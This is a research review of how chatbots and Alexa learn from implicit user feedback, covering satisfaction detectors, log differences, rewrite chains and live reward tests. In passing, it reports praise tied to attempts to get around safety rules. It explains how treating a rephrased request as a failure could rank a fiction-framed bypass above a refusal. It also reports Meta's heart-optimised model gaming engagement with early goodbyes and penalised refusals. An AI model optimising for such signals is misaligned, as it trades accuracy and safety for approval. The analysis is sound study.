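The scores on individual criteria suggest a different explanation, which is that praise in WildChat seems to come disproportionately from people who asked for creative writing. Praised WildChat requests scored 0.546 for creativity, against 0.236 for random ones, but they were less specific and called for less technical accuracy and domain knowledge. Without the creativity criterion, their average falls to 0.295, below the 0.327 for random requests. Fine-tuning only on praised answers would then train a model on too many stories if the data came from WildChat, and on too many answers that break safety rules if the data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

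### Testers, free users and what transfers between logs

These differences fit what is known about the users, since many LMSYS users were testing models and WildChat users brought their own tasks. Neither group is representative of chatbot users in general. The LMSYS conversations come from about 210,000 people, who talked to 25 models between April and August 2023 on the comparison site or a demo page for the Vicuna chatbot. The WildChat conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024 and used GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4.

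Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, measured how different such logs are. They removed giveaways such as the placeholders that LMSYS-Chat-1M uses for names, then trained a classifier on only the user's messages to identify which log each conversation came from. It distinguished WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M correctly 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

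They then selected conversations so that the two logs matched in topic, length, what users wanted done, and how later messages related to earlier ones. Accuracy fell only to 74.9 percent. Balancing the topics is therefore not enough to make one log a substitute for the other.

Two logs can have similar rates of some behaviors even when a classifier can tell the logs apart. Suh and Chang also had a language model label how users followed up. Users retried or revised an earlier request in 19.5 percent of WildChat conversations, 18.0 percent of LMSYS conversations, and 33.1 percent of those in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. The extraction software of Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 continuing conversations in WildChat and 454 of the first 1,000 in LMSYS.

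Retries thus seem about equally frequent in the two main public logs, LMSYS and WildChat, but not in every collection. What praise indicates differs more between the two logs. Adult or illicit content appeared in 10.4 percent of LMSYS conversations and 4.6 percent of WildChat ones, which fits with attempts to get around safety rules playing a larger role in LMSYS praise.

Suh and Chang also trained models to imitate users. On LMSYS messages, a model trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M had a perplexity of 5.43, compared with 6.14 for one trained on WildChat. Lower perplexity means a model predicts the text better. A system that learns how users react in one log will be somewhat worse at predicting reactions in another.

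### ChatGPT conversations and coding agents

The largest study of ordinary use found far more satisfaction than the public logs suggest. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to label each interaction in a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations as good, bad or unknown, based on the user's next message (Solveo, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*). Good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was seven to one for self-expression and about two to one for multimedia and technical help.

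In the LMSYS sample, negative feedback had outnumbered praise by ten to one. Part of the reversal may be real, since ChatGPT had better models by 2025 and fewer of its users were testing them. But the two studies also defined positive feedback differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted only thanks, praise or confirmation, while the other study's label for a good interaction could also cover a user who cheerfully moves on to the next step.

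The labels are also unreliable. The check on the software used 149 WildChat conversations, and Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that human annotators agreed only slightly on interaction quality (kappa 0.13), so their labels cannot confirm that the software is right. A four-to-one ratio could also change a great deal under slightly different instructions.

Potts and Sudhof first identified failures, then examined how many were visible in what users wrote. They excluded adversarial and explicit conversations and had Claude Opus 4.6 label the rest of their WildChat sample. It found a failure in 63 percent of conversations. Of these failures, 12 percent were visible, 9 percent were partly visible, and 79 percent were invisible. Visible and partly visible failures together appeared in about 13 percent of all conversations, close to the 12 percent of LMSYS conversations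 in which software found feedback.

The estimate of invisible failures is less certain. The most common type is the "walkaway", in which a conversation ends abruptly, but a satisfied user may leave the same way. The share of failures that were invisible fell to 50 percent among conversations with more than one user message. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models and found substantially fewer failures. Most were still invisible, which is almost guaranteed because a conversation with one user message contains no user reaction.

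The highest recent rate of pushback in a large log comes from programmers. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands, for *SWE-chat*. The September 2026 version contains more than 229,000 user prompts. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. Including mid-task interruptions raises the figure to 50.2 percent.

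Language models labelled these logs too. The users were open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so other programmers may behave differently. The rate is per prompt, and sessions averaged about 13 prompts. Still, programmers have good reason to report problems, because they can run the code and see it fail.

Despite the frequent pushback, 87.5 percent of sessions scored at least 50 when the same project had a language model rate their success from 0 to 100. The most common type of user was an "expert nitpicker", who knew what they wanted and corrected the agent until they got it. Users also rejected work without saying so, which a count of messages can miss. Baumann and colleagues compared what the agents wrote with what developers saved to their projects and found that developers had deleted about 30 percent of the agents' code.

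## Tests of whether software can detect satisfaction from text

Software produces the largest counts of feedback, so their accuracy depends on how well it can detect what users think. Researchers test this by comparing the software's output with labels they treat as correct. Some use the user's own rating, such as a score or a thumbs-up. If software can predict these ratings, it can detect how satisfied people say they are, at least among the kind of people who give ratings. Other researchers ask an outside annotator to read the conversation and guess how the user felt. Matching that guess shows that the software classifies a conversation much as a stranger would, but both may misjudge the user in the same way.

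A third group of studies tests only whether software can detect feedback in a message, which an annotator can usually identify from the wording. A detector that passes this test can find complaints and thanks, but it has no basis for flagging a user who is unhappy and doesn't say so. A high score on any of these tests doesn't show whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

Most of the studies report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that the software was right to flag, and recall is the share of real cases that it found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

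### The user's reply and the chatbot's confidence

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) used the same data to compare several ways of detecting user satisfaction. The researchers were building a chatbot that asked for advice when its user seemed unhappy and later retrained on the conversations. Paid workers made small talk with the chatbot and rated each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3 or higher as satisfied. They threw out answers rated 2 to separate the groups more cleanly.

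| Method for finding dissatisfied users | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot has low confidence in its best answer | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Chatbot's two best answers score about the same | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Word patterns in the user's reply | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Satisfaction classifier, 1,000 training examples | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Satisfaction classifier, 40,000 training examples | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

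The word patterns were six hand-written rules that matched phrases such as "makes no sense", "what are you talking about?" and "umm". Users whose messages matched were nearly always dissatisfied, but the rules missed almost three-quarters of the dissatisfied users, who complained in other words. The satisfaction classifier, which learned from rated examples, found most of them.

The methods based on the chatbot's confidence have a higher F1 than the word patterns, but this is misleading. The second method has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.38, the same scores that flagging every answer would give if 38 percent of the answers were bad. When Hancock and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.5, recall fell to 0.04.

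A chatbot's confidence in a reply is a poor guide to whether the reply is good, partly because many questions have several good answers. If a user asks about seafood, the chatbot could say that it loves it or that fish is gross, and low confidence in choosing between the two doesn't make either reply bad. A chatbot that is bad at choosing replies is also likely to be bad at detecting its mistakes. The user only has to recognise a mistake after it has happened, which is easier than avoiding one, and will often object explicitly.

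Forty times as much training data improved the classifier's precision but not its recall. It still missed about one bad answer in six, perhaps because some users' replies didn't show what they thought. The test was also fairly easy. It left out answers that workers rated 2, including one to which the worker replied "do you play any instruments?", which looks like a satisfied reply. Workers rated each answer as they replied to it, which may have made their replies match their ratings more closely than usual. The chatbot's mistakes were also obvious. When it wrote "tights with peanut butter peas", the worker replied "what???" Users are less likely to react that way when a current chatbot gets a date wrong.

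Very good answers were much harder to detect. Hancock and colleagues used more than 34,000 examples to train another classifier to separate answers rated 5 from those rated 1 to 3. Its precision did not exceed 0.70 at any setting that found at least a tenth of the top answers. People tend to complain in similar ways, but they usually respond to an excellent answer by simply continuing the conversation.

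### A scoring rubric from rated conversations

Jiang and colleagues (2015) and Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) predicted users' ratings of voice assistants. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) used likes and dislikes that people clicked in Bing Copilot, the company's chatbot. Its method, SPUR, uses GPT-4 to identify how users express satisfaction or dissatisfaction in rated conversations. The WildFeedback project later used SPUR to find training data.

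In the first of SPUR's three steps, GPT-4 reads a conversation the user liked and lists up to three ways the user's messages expressed satisfaction, or replies that there were none. It does the same for dissatisfaction in conversations the user disliked.

In the second step, GPT-4 condenses these reasons into a rubric. There are too many to read at once, so it writes a ten-item list from the first 100 reasons and updates the list with each new batch of 100. The final list is the rubric. SPUR makes one rubric for satisfaction, with items such as thanking the chatbot or asking curious follow-up questions, and another for dissatisfaction, with items such as repeating a request.

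In the third step, GPT-4 scores new conversations. For each of the 20 items, it decides whether the item applies and, if so, rates from 1 to 10 how much it is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. The final score is the satisfaction total minus the dissatisfaction total. In the conversation about the water notice, GPT-4 might give 7 for gratitude, 6 for repetition and 5 for negative feedback, for a score of 7 − 11 = −4. The user got a usable notice in the end, though, and might still have clicked the like button.

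SPUR learned from 400 rated conversations and predicted the clicks in Bing Copilot with 78.4 percent accuracy. GPT-4 without the rubric reached 76.6 percent. An older method, ASAP, reached 69.5 percent, with exactly the same precision and F1 as a model that gives every conversation the same label. SPUR was therefore about nine percentage points more accurate than such a model, and the rubric accounted for about two of those points.

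A reward model did far worse, at 34.6 percent. Lin and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot stand in for user satisfaction because they learn from people who were not in the conversation. That may be true, but the results are also consistent with the reward model giving the same label every time, and the cutoff that turned its scores into labels may be the problem.

Lin and colleagues also tested SPUR on three sets of booking and recommendation dialogues, using satisfaction labels from Sun and colleagues (2021). These labels are for single turns, but SPUR needs one per conversation. When a conversation contained both satisfied and dissatisfied turns, Lin and colleagues kept the first label and cut the conversation off before the first turn that contradicted it. A user who was satisfied at first and dissatisfied later would therefore count as satisfied, and the dissatisfied turns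 would be left out of the test.

SPUR's accuracy on these dialogues ranged from 64.4 to 76.6 percent, compared with 57.3 to 75.2 percent for GPT-4 without the rubric. *CAUSE*, a study of satisfaction in task-oriented dialogue, criticises the benchmarks in this field because most of the users in them are satisfied. A detector can do well on such data even if it is not very good at recognising dissatisfaction.

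The Bing Copilot rubric did not transfer well to other datasets. Replacing it with one learned from each dataset's own dialogues raised F1 by 20.8 percent on the booking dataset MultiWOZ and by over 9 percent on each of the others. Eight of the ten signs of dissatisfaction found in MultiWOZ, such as having to settle for a less suitable option, were not in the Bing Copilot rubric.

SPUR also scores whole conversations, while a trainer usually needs to know which answer failed. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested SPUR on single messages, where it did relatively poorly, and reported better results from a method that retrieves descriptions of how users express satisfaction.

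Running GPT-4 on billions of conversations would be too expensive, so Lin and colleagues trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels for gratitude and negative feedback. They ran the classifiers in the live product for a week and compared the results with the feedback users gave by clicking. Users gave more positive feedback by clicking and more negative feedback in words, so a model that predicts clicks well may misjudge the satisfaction of people who only type.

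### Finding the feedback itself

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' extraction method only tries to find messages that contain feedback. They give Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, descriptions of the five categories and instruct it to copy out each matching passage. A script then discards any passage that doesn't appear in a user's message. In the test, they counted an extracted passage as correct if it lay within a passage the annotator had marked and was at least half its length.

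The error counts given earlier amount to a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.58. When the category also had to be right, precision fell to 0.28 and recall to 0.38. The software never used the category for errors that a user points out without correcting, so it would have misfiled or missed "That's still wrong." But when it found real feedback, it did not confuse praise with complaints.

Suppose 1,000 user messages contain 100 cases of feedback. With these scores, the software finds 58 of them and misses 42. It flags about 135 messages, so about 77 of the flags are false. If a trainer penalised the answer before each flagged complaint, most of the penalised answers would probably be ones nobody had complained about.

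Precision also depends on how common feedback is. In this example, the software wrongly flags 77 of the 900 messages without feedback, or 8.6 percent. With the same error rates, in a log where only 50 of every 1,000 messages contain feedback, it would find 29 of them and wrongly flag 81 others, so precision would drop to 26 percent. If 300 of every 1,000 contained feedback, precision would rise to 74 percent. Since the rate of feedback varies so much between logs, precision measured on one log is a poor guide to precision on another.

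Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with examples and compared it with the original, using GPT-4o-mini for both. In their easier test, the model saw one request, one answer and a follow-up that always contained feedback. The new prompt found 69 percent of the feedback and the old one 45 percent. The reported precision was 100 percent for the new prompt and 84 percent for the old one. Because every follow-up contained feedback, the model could not flag one by mistake, so the 100 percent is meaningless and the 84 percent should not have been possible.

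In the harder test, the model labelled every follow-up in whole conversations. The new prompt had 36 percent recall and 61 percent precision, and the old one had 27 percent recall and 76 percent precision. These scores do not fit the hand count, according to which flagging every message would have beaten both prompts on both measures. The new prompt's reported accuracy was also lower for telling feedback from no feedback (42 percent) than for the harder task of separating positive, negative and none (55 percent). The drop in recall between the two tests is plausible, since picking feedback out of a long conversation is harder than classifying a single exchange, but its exact size is less trustworthy.

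Newer detectors may well be better, but it is hard to say by how much. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) sorts follow-up messages into four kinds of response to a chatbot's claims and recommendations. One person checked 650 of the software's labels without seeing where the messages came from. The check supports the software's precision but does not measure recall, because finding what the software missed requires a different sample. No second person labelled the messages, so it is unclear how often people would agree. The paper proposes a further check that would include short acknowledgements and corrections phrased as questions, both of which are easy to misread.

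### Predicting a rating before the user replies

Other software is meant to predict satisfaction without the user's reply, which would help with the many answers that get no reply. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 6,474 answers that 90 Chinese users had rated from 1 to 5. The users were planning meals, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill. The LLM judges were given the conversation up to the answer but not the next message.

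Judges given no other information about the user did badly. The best had a correlation of 0.21 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A judge modelled on SPUR had a correlation of 0.13 and an F1 of 0.30 for finding dissatisfied users. This test is harsh on SPUR because the method relies on users' written reactions, and the most relevant reaction was missing. All the judges also ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B.

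Copying the rating that the same user gave a similar earlier answer worked better, with a correlation of 0.33. Wang and colleagues got the best results, a correlation of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.37, from a judge given a summary of the user's past ratings on other tasks, including what separated a 3 from a 4 for that person. They then adjusted its scores to match how generously the user usually rated. People evidently use the scale differently, so some of the apparent disagreement about answers comes from different rating habits.

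Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built the prediction of satisfaction into a user simulator. This is a language model that plays the user so that developers can train a chatbot without real people. After each answer, the simulator writes a private evaluation and then the user's next message. The evaluation includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a reaction, which can be critique, praise or neutral. The simulators learned from evaluations that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote for 238,636 user messages in WildChat. Gemini labelled 14 percent of the reactions as critique and 1.3 percent as praise, and counted follow-up questions as neutral.

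Naous and colleagues then checked whether the simulators complained at the same points as real users. The trained simulators had F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.73, depending on their size. A simulator that complained every time would have scored about 0.54, because the test set contained an unusually large share of complaints. Simulators that had learned to write user messages without evaluations did slightly better, at 0.72 to 0.74. All the simulators received a summary of what the user wanted from the conversation. Without it, the F1 scores of the simulators with evaluations fell to between 0.59 and 0.65.

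The ratings had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.45 with Gemini's, but Gemini's ratings were also guesses. A better test used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing that the users themselves had rated. The simulators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the users' ratings. The same models without this training, prompted to act as users, had ratings with a correlation of 0.24 to 0.34. The improvement was clear for the two smaller models, but for the largest it could have been due to chance.

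Naous and colleagues also trained a small chatbot on the simulated ratings. The share of requirements it met on a set of difficult requests rose from 28.8 to 41.4 percent. Ratings from a separate, larger judge raised the share to 41.1 percent but required more than twice as much computation. Ratings from an untrained simulator raised it to 40.5 percent, so teaching the simulator to rate added little. Gemini decided which requirements the chatbot had met and had also written the evaluations used to train the simulators, so the improvement may partly reflect Gemini's standards. The researchers did not test whether real users were happier with the chatbot.

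### Thanks, politeness and other languages

A thank-you is easy to find but can be hard to interpret. In the conversation about the water notice, "Great, thanks" came right after the advice to fill a bucket. The (x, y, o) format records that advice as y and treats the thanks as feedback on it, but the user may have been grateful for the notice or just ending the conversation. SPUR's rubric for MultiWOZ counts a polite goodbye without complaints as a sign of satisfaction, which would include one from someone who had given up. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2026 paper by removing all positive feedback after extraction.

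Politeness can also hide a complaint. SPUR's rubric for Bing Copilot counts a correction as a sign of satisfaction if the user is cooperative and respectful. If a chatbot writes a notice with the wrong day, "Thanks, but could you change Thursday to Tuesday?" might raise the score, while a curt "No, it's Tuesday" might lower it. This makes some sense for estimating the user's mood, but it would mislead a trainer who wants to know whether the notice was right. In booking dialogues, software could make the opposite mistake and detect a complaint where there is none, since "No, it needs to be near Seattle" may only add a preference that the user hadn't mentioned.

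Sarcasm makes a user's words an unreliable sign of satisfaction. If the chatbot gets the day wrong in a notice for the third time and the user writes "Great, thanks", a detector can recognize the sarcasm only if it detects that the day is still wrong. SPUR instructs GPT-4 to judge the user's messages and to consider the chatbot's answers only as context. A capable model could still find the error in those answers and recognize the sarcasm.

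People also differ in how directly they complain, and most of these tests cover few languages. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured their method's accuracy only on English conversations, then applied it to all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains many other languages. The Bing Copilot data was multilingual, but SPUR's accuracy on it is a single figure for all languages combined. Wang and colleagues warn that their results may reflect the habits of Chinese speakers, and of students in particular. A detector trained on blunt complaints would probably miss more dissatisfaction among users who complain indirectly. A trainer who treats the absence of a complaint as approval would then count bad answers to those users as good.

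## Live product tests that learn from repeated and rephrased requests

A company that runs a chatbot or voice assistant can test a change with a live A/B test, which randomly assigns each user or request to the current system or the changed one. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Logs can show that people who reworded a request in a certain way tended to succeed, but not whether the people who gave up would also have succeeded if the system had used that wording for them.

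Amazon tested a system that learns from rephrased requests on Alexa, its voice assistant. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a customer who asks for the band Imagine Dragons. The speech recogniser produces "play maj and dragons", and Alexa replies that it can't find the artist. Some customers give up, some ask for pop music instead, and some repeat the request more clearly. The system collects rewordings that worked. When the recogniser next produces "play maj and dragons" for any customer, the system changes the text to "play imagine dragons" before Alexa interprets it. Alexa doesn't ask the customer to confirm the change, because the question would also be a nuisance.

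### Sessions as paths to success or failure

The system learned from three months of logs from millions of customers. Ponnusamy and colleagues divided the logs into sessions, each a series of requests from one customer to one device with gaps of at most 45 seconds. They labelled a session as ending in failure if the customer interrupted Alexa with a word such as "stop", or left after Alexa had been unable to carry out the request. They labelled all other sessions as ending in success. This definition of success is generous, since it includes sessions where a customer gets the wrong song and lets it play.

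Customers word the same request in many ways, so the system groups requests that Alexa interprets the same way. For example, Alexa interprets "play despicable me" as a request for music with the album name "despicable me". There were about a million interpretations.

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others, where the next move depends only on the current state. The chain is absorbing if some states are impossible to leave and every other state can eventually lead to one of them. In the Alexa chain, success and failure are the absorbing states, and the interpretations are the states a session passes through before reaching one of them. The probability of moving from interpretation A to interpretation B is the share of A's occurrences in the logs where B came next.

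Let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving between interpretations in one step. Q² then gives the probabilities for exactly two steps, Q³ for three, and so on. Adding them all up, with the identity matrix I standing for zero steps, gives

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

The entry N(s, t) is the average number of times a session that starts at interpretation s visits interpretation t. Multiplying it by the probability that t leads straight to success gives

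P(a session starting at s ends in success at t) = N(s, t) × P(success | t)

The system calculates this value for every t that sessions can reach from s, including s itself, and picks the t with the highest value. If that is s, it leaves the request unchanged. The values for all t add up to the total chance of success from s.

Suppose that customers say "play maj and dragons" 100 times. In 40 cases the customer gives up, in 10 they repeat the request, in 40 they switch to "play imagine dragons" and in 10 to "play pop music". Requests for the band then succeed 90 percent of the time and requests for pop music 80 percent of the time, and the remaining sessions fail. Because one in ten customers repeats the original request, a session visits it 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1.11 times on average. Multiplying 1.11 by the share of customers who switch to another request gives the average visits to that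 request, such as 1.11 × 0.4 = 0.44 for the band.

| Interpretation | Average visits | Chance of immediate success | Chance that the session ends in success here |
|---|---|---|---|
| "play maj and dragons" | 1.11 | 0 | 0 |
| "play imagine dragons" | 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| "play pop music" | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.09 |

"Play imagine dragons" scores highest, so it becomes the rewrite. Without the rewrite, 49 percent of these sessions end in success, while with it 90 percent would succeed at the first attempt, assuming that everyone whose speech was transcribed as "maj and dragons" wanted the band.

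### Fewer defects in the live test

Ponnusamy and colleagues released the rewrites in an A/B test and monitored them for over two weeks. Among requests for which the system had a rewrite, defects fell by more than 30 percent compared with leaving the requests unchanged. The reduction across all Alexa requests would be smaller. Three months after the release, they counted the rewrites that had made a statistically significant difference and found 11.8 that made things better for each one that made them worse. This ratio counts distinct rewrites, so a harmful rewrite of a very common request counts the same as one of a rare request.

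A longer version of the paper, *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2021), explains what counted as a defect. A language model, fine-tuned on a fairly small set of hand-labelled examples, scored each exchange for dissatisfaction using the request, Alexa's response and other context. This measure differs from the success and failure labels in the chain, but both depend heavily on how customers react, so a customer who lets the wrong song play could look satisfied on both.

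As a more independent check, human annotators judged 5,679 pairs of requests and rewrites. They found 93.4 percent of the rewrites accurate, with 12 improvements for every rewrite that made things worse. That is close to the ratio in the live test, so the live result is less likely to merely reflect quirks of the model that scores defects.

A neural network trained on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrasings was accurate on only 55.2 percent of the same requests. The comparison favours the chain, because the sample included only requests the chain had rewritten. But the network also couldn't identify requests that needed no rewriting, and it didn't account for how often customers had made each change.

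A separate nine-week trial found one new interaction with Alexa for every two corrections. Ponnusamy and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, which is plausible if customers were asking for more things they wanted. But some customers may have been asking Alexa to undo a correction, and a count of interactions alone can't rule that out.

### Withdrawing bad rewrites

Some rewrites become harmful after the system has learned them. When Alexa couldn't play "carter five" by Lil Wayne, customers asked for "carter four" instead, and the system learned to replace the first request with the second. Once the newer album became available, anyone who asked for it would get the older one.

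A guardrail therefore compares how often a request leads to a defect with and without the rewrite, using a standard test for the difference between two proportions. It withdraws the rewrite if the defect rate is significantly higher with it. In the 2021 version, this check ran every four hours, while the chain updated daily.

In one example from the paper, a rewrite drops the artist's name from "play walk hard by dewey cox". The original request led to defects in 6 of 8 cases and the rewrite in 8 of 24. The paper calls the improvement significant at the 0.01 level, but the test gives a p-value of about 0.02. Keeping the rewrite is still reasonable because nothing suggests that it is worse. The example also shows that even a service with millions of users can have very little data on a single request.

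For rare rewrites, the guardrail estimates defect rates from similar rewrites. It predicted that dropping the artist from "play happier by d. j. marshmello" would raise the defect rate from 30.9 to 60.5 percent, so it removed that rewrite. Annotators checked 152 removals and judged 113 of them justified. But Ponnusamy and colleagues estimate that about 6.4 percent of distinct rewrites were bad and that the guardrail removed only 12.9 percent of those. It probably does better on common requests, where there is more data, so it should protect more than 12.9 percent of affected customers.

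### Learning from its own rewrites

A rewriting system also changes the logs it later learns from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) found that this can undo a good rewrite or entrench a bad one.

Suppose the speech recogniser often turns "play team" into "play theme", and the system learns to replace "play theme" with "play team by lorde". Customers get the right song and stop rephrasing. If the next round of training uses only the recogniser's output and the session's outcome, "play theme" appears to work without the rewrite. The system drops the rewrite, requests start failing again, and the system eventually relearns the same rewrite.

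Recording each rewrite as if the customer had said it next avoids this problem but creates another. If "play la da dee" worked until the system began changing it to "play lady", customers will complain or rephrase. The chain treats "play lady" as a step that customers took and attributes the resulting failures to "play la da dee" as well. The original request then appears to fail more often than it does, and the system learns that two different songs are the same request.

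The 2022 fix keeps both routes in the chain, one through the rewrite and one that skips it, and adjusts their weights. The route through the rewrite gets more weight if customers do better with the rewrite than without it, according to a model that scores the quality of interactions. The weights also depend on how closely the rewrite resembles the customer's next words in spelling and sound. This keeps good rewrites in the chain while gradually reducing the influence of bad ones.

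In offline tests, the older chain got worse as it retrained on new logs, while the revised one improved. Amazon then ran an A/B test for nearly six weeks in six languages. The revised version had fewer defects than the older one, with reductions ranging from 22.7 percent in German to 31.2 percent in French. The evidence is slightly more circular than in 2019, because the scores that set the weights probably also determined what counted as a defect in the test. Widely used rewrites that suddenly go bad also remain a problem, because the chain may need a similar amount of negative feedback to outweigh their long record of success.

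Other versions changed how the system finds or chooses a rewrite. Fan and colleagues (2021) built a version that searches for candidate rewrites, and Yuan and colleagues (2021) used a graph of requests to improve the matching. Shi and colleagues (2021) used the chain to suggest candidates, then ranked them with a neural model that learned from negative feedback.

### What a new wording can mean

These systems all rely on the assumption that a customer who asks again didn't get what they wanted. This assumption works well for misheard words. When a customer repeats "play imagine dragons" more clearly, they still want the same thing, and the second request shows what it was.

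It fits less well when the customer changes their mind. Someone who asks for "carter four" after failing to get "carter five" really did fail and then succeed, but the two requests aren't equivalent, and the chain treats the change as a correction. If only 20 of the 100 customers in the worked example had switched to Imagine Dragons and 25 had settled for pop music, pop music would have scored 0.22 and the band 0.20. The system would then play pop music for everyone, including those who would have repeated the band's name. One of the bad rewrites in the Alexa papers, "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs", probably arose similarly, as customers tried different things and ended up with something generic.

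A user may also refine a request after a good answer. Suppose that 45 percent of customers who ask Alexa for Imagine Dragons let the music play, 5 percent stop it, and 50 percent then ask for one particular song, which plays successfully 95 percent of the time. The song scores 0.475 and the band 0.45, so Alexa would start playing that song for anyone who asks for the band. In practice, customers would ask for many different songs, so no single song would be likely to outscore the band. The same problem arises when a chatbot user likes a story and asks for a shorter version.

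The chain more easily handles requests that people repeat because they want variety. Suppose 60 percent of people who ask for a joke ask for another, 38 percent stop there satisfied and 2 percent interrupt. A trainer who treats every repeat as a failure would mark most of the jokes as bad. The chain gives the request a score of 0.38 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.95 and leaves it unchanged. However, it also doesn't penalize repeats when someone has to repeat a misheard request five times before it works.

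Refusals are the most troublesome case for chatbots. A user who asks for something dangerous may be refused, recast the request as fiction and get an answer. If rephrasing is taken as a sign that the first response failed, the refusal counts as a failure and the answer as a success. A system that rewrites requests would then help other users get around the refusal, and a trainer who turns rephrasings into preference pairs would rank the dangerous answer above it. But if the chatbot refused a harmless request by mistake, ranking the answer above the refusal would be correct. The rewording can look similar in both cases, so the trainer has to judge whether the original request was harmful.

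### Why pooling suits short commands

Pooling data across customers helps Alexa because many people make the same short request and want the same thing. A correction that thousands of people make far outweighs one customer's unusual second choice. The system can store each rewrite as a pair, such as "play babe shark" and "play baby shark", and look it up almost instantly.

Long prompts to a chatbot rarely recur word for word, and their meaning often depends on the earlier conversation. Even when two people ask for a notice about a water shutoff, one person's rewording can't supply the details the other's notice needs, such as that the water will be off on Tuesday. Pooling many users' reactions can still reveal general patterns, for example that people who ask for a notice want the text rather than advice on writing one. Developers of language models therefore tend to pool reactions by training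 a model that can apply what it learns from them to new requests.

### Retries, hearts and dissatisfied follow-ups

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes early live tests on Chai, an app where chatbots play fictional characters, friends and mentors. The researchers trained reward models on millions of past messages. In some versions, an answer counted as bad if the user had pressed the retry button, while in others it counted as good if the user kept chatting. The chatbot then generated several answers, typically four, and the reward model chose one.

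Selecting for answers that avoided retries lengthened conversations much less than selecting for answers that kept people chatting. The researchers were not surprised, since the second signal is nearly the same as conversation length. In a less circular 30-day test with new users, using either signal or both brought more people back to the app than using no reward model. But coming back is a measure of engagement and doesn't show that the answers were accurate or good for the user. On an entertainment app, a retry may also just mean that the user wants another version of the scene.

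Meta's test used heart reactions instead of follow-up messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would add a heart to an answer. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

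| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand, so the 28 percent increase amounts to roughly 280 extra hearts per million messages. That increase is far too large to be luck. The 9.7 percent increase is less certain, because its p-value of 0.034 was calculated as if every prompt were independent, even though one user can send many.

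The test used hearts both to train the model and to measure success. By that measure alone, the version with the highest weight was the best of the three, but it scored lower on helpfulness, as judged by a separate reward model trained on annotators' judgements. Han and colleagues also read the answers and found that the tone had become bubblier. Users often give hearts at the end of a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model with the highest weight said goodbye too early. In one conversation, it answered gibberish with repeated farewells.

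The heart predictor also tended to penalise valid refusals, and removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter this. They also found that the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so training the chatbot on it was unlikely to make its answers more accurate.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has gone furthest in shortening the time between a user's reaction and a new model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how it had already trained its code-suggestion model on whether programmers accepted or rejected the suggestions. For Composer, its coding agent, Cursor also uses what happens after the agent has done some work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (dated to March 2026 by Daily Dose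 of DS), reports that Cursor can turn user reactions into rewards, update the model, check it on standard tests and release it within about five hours. Because the feedback comes from the version in use, training is less likely to act on faults that an earlier update has already fixed.

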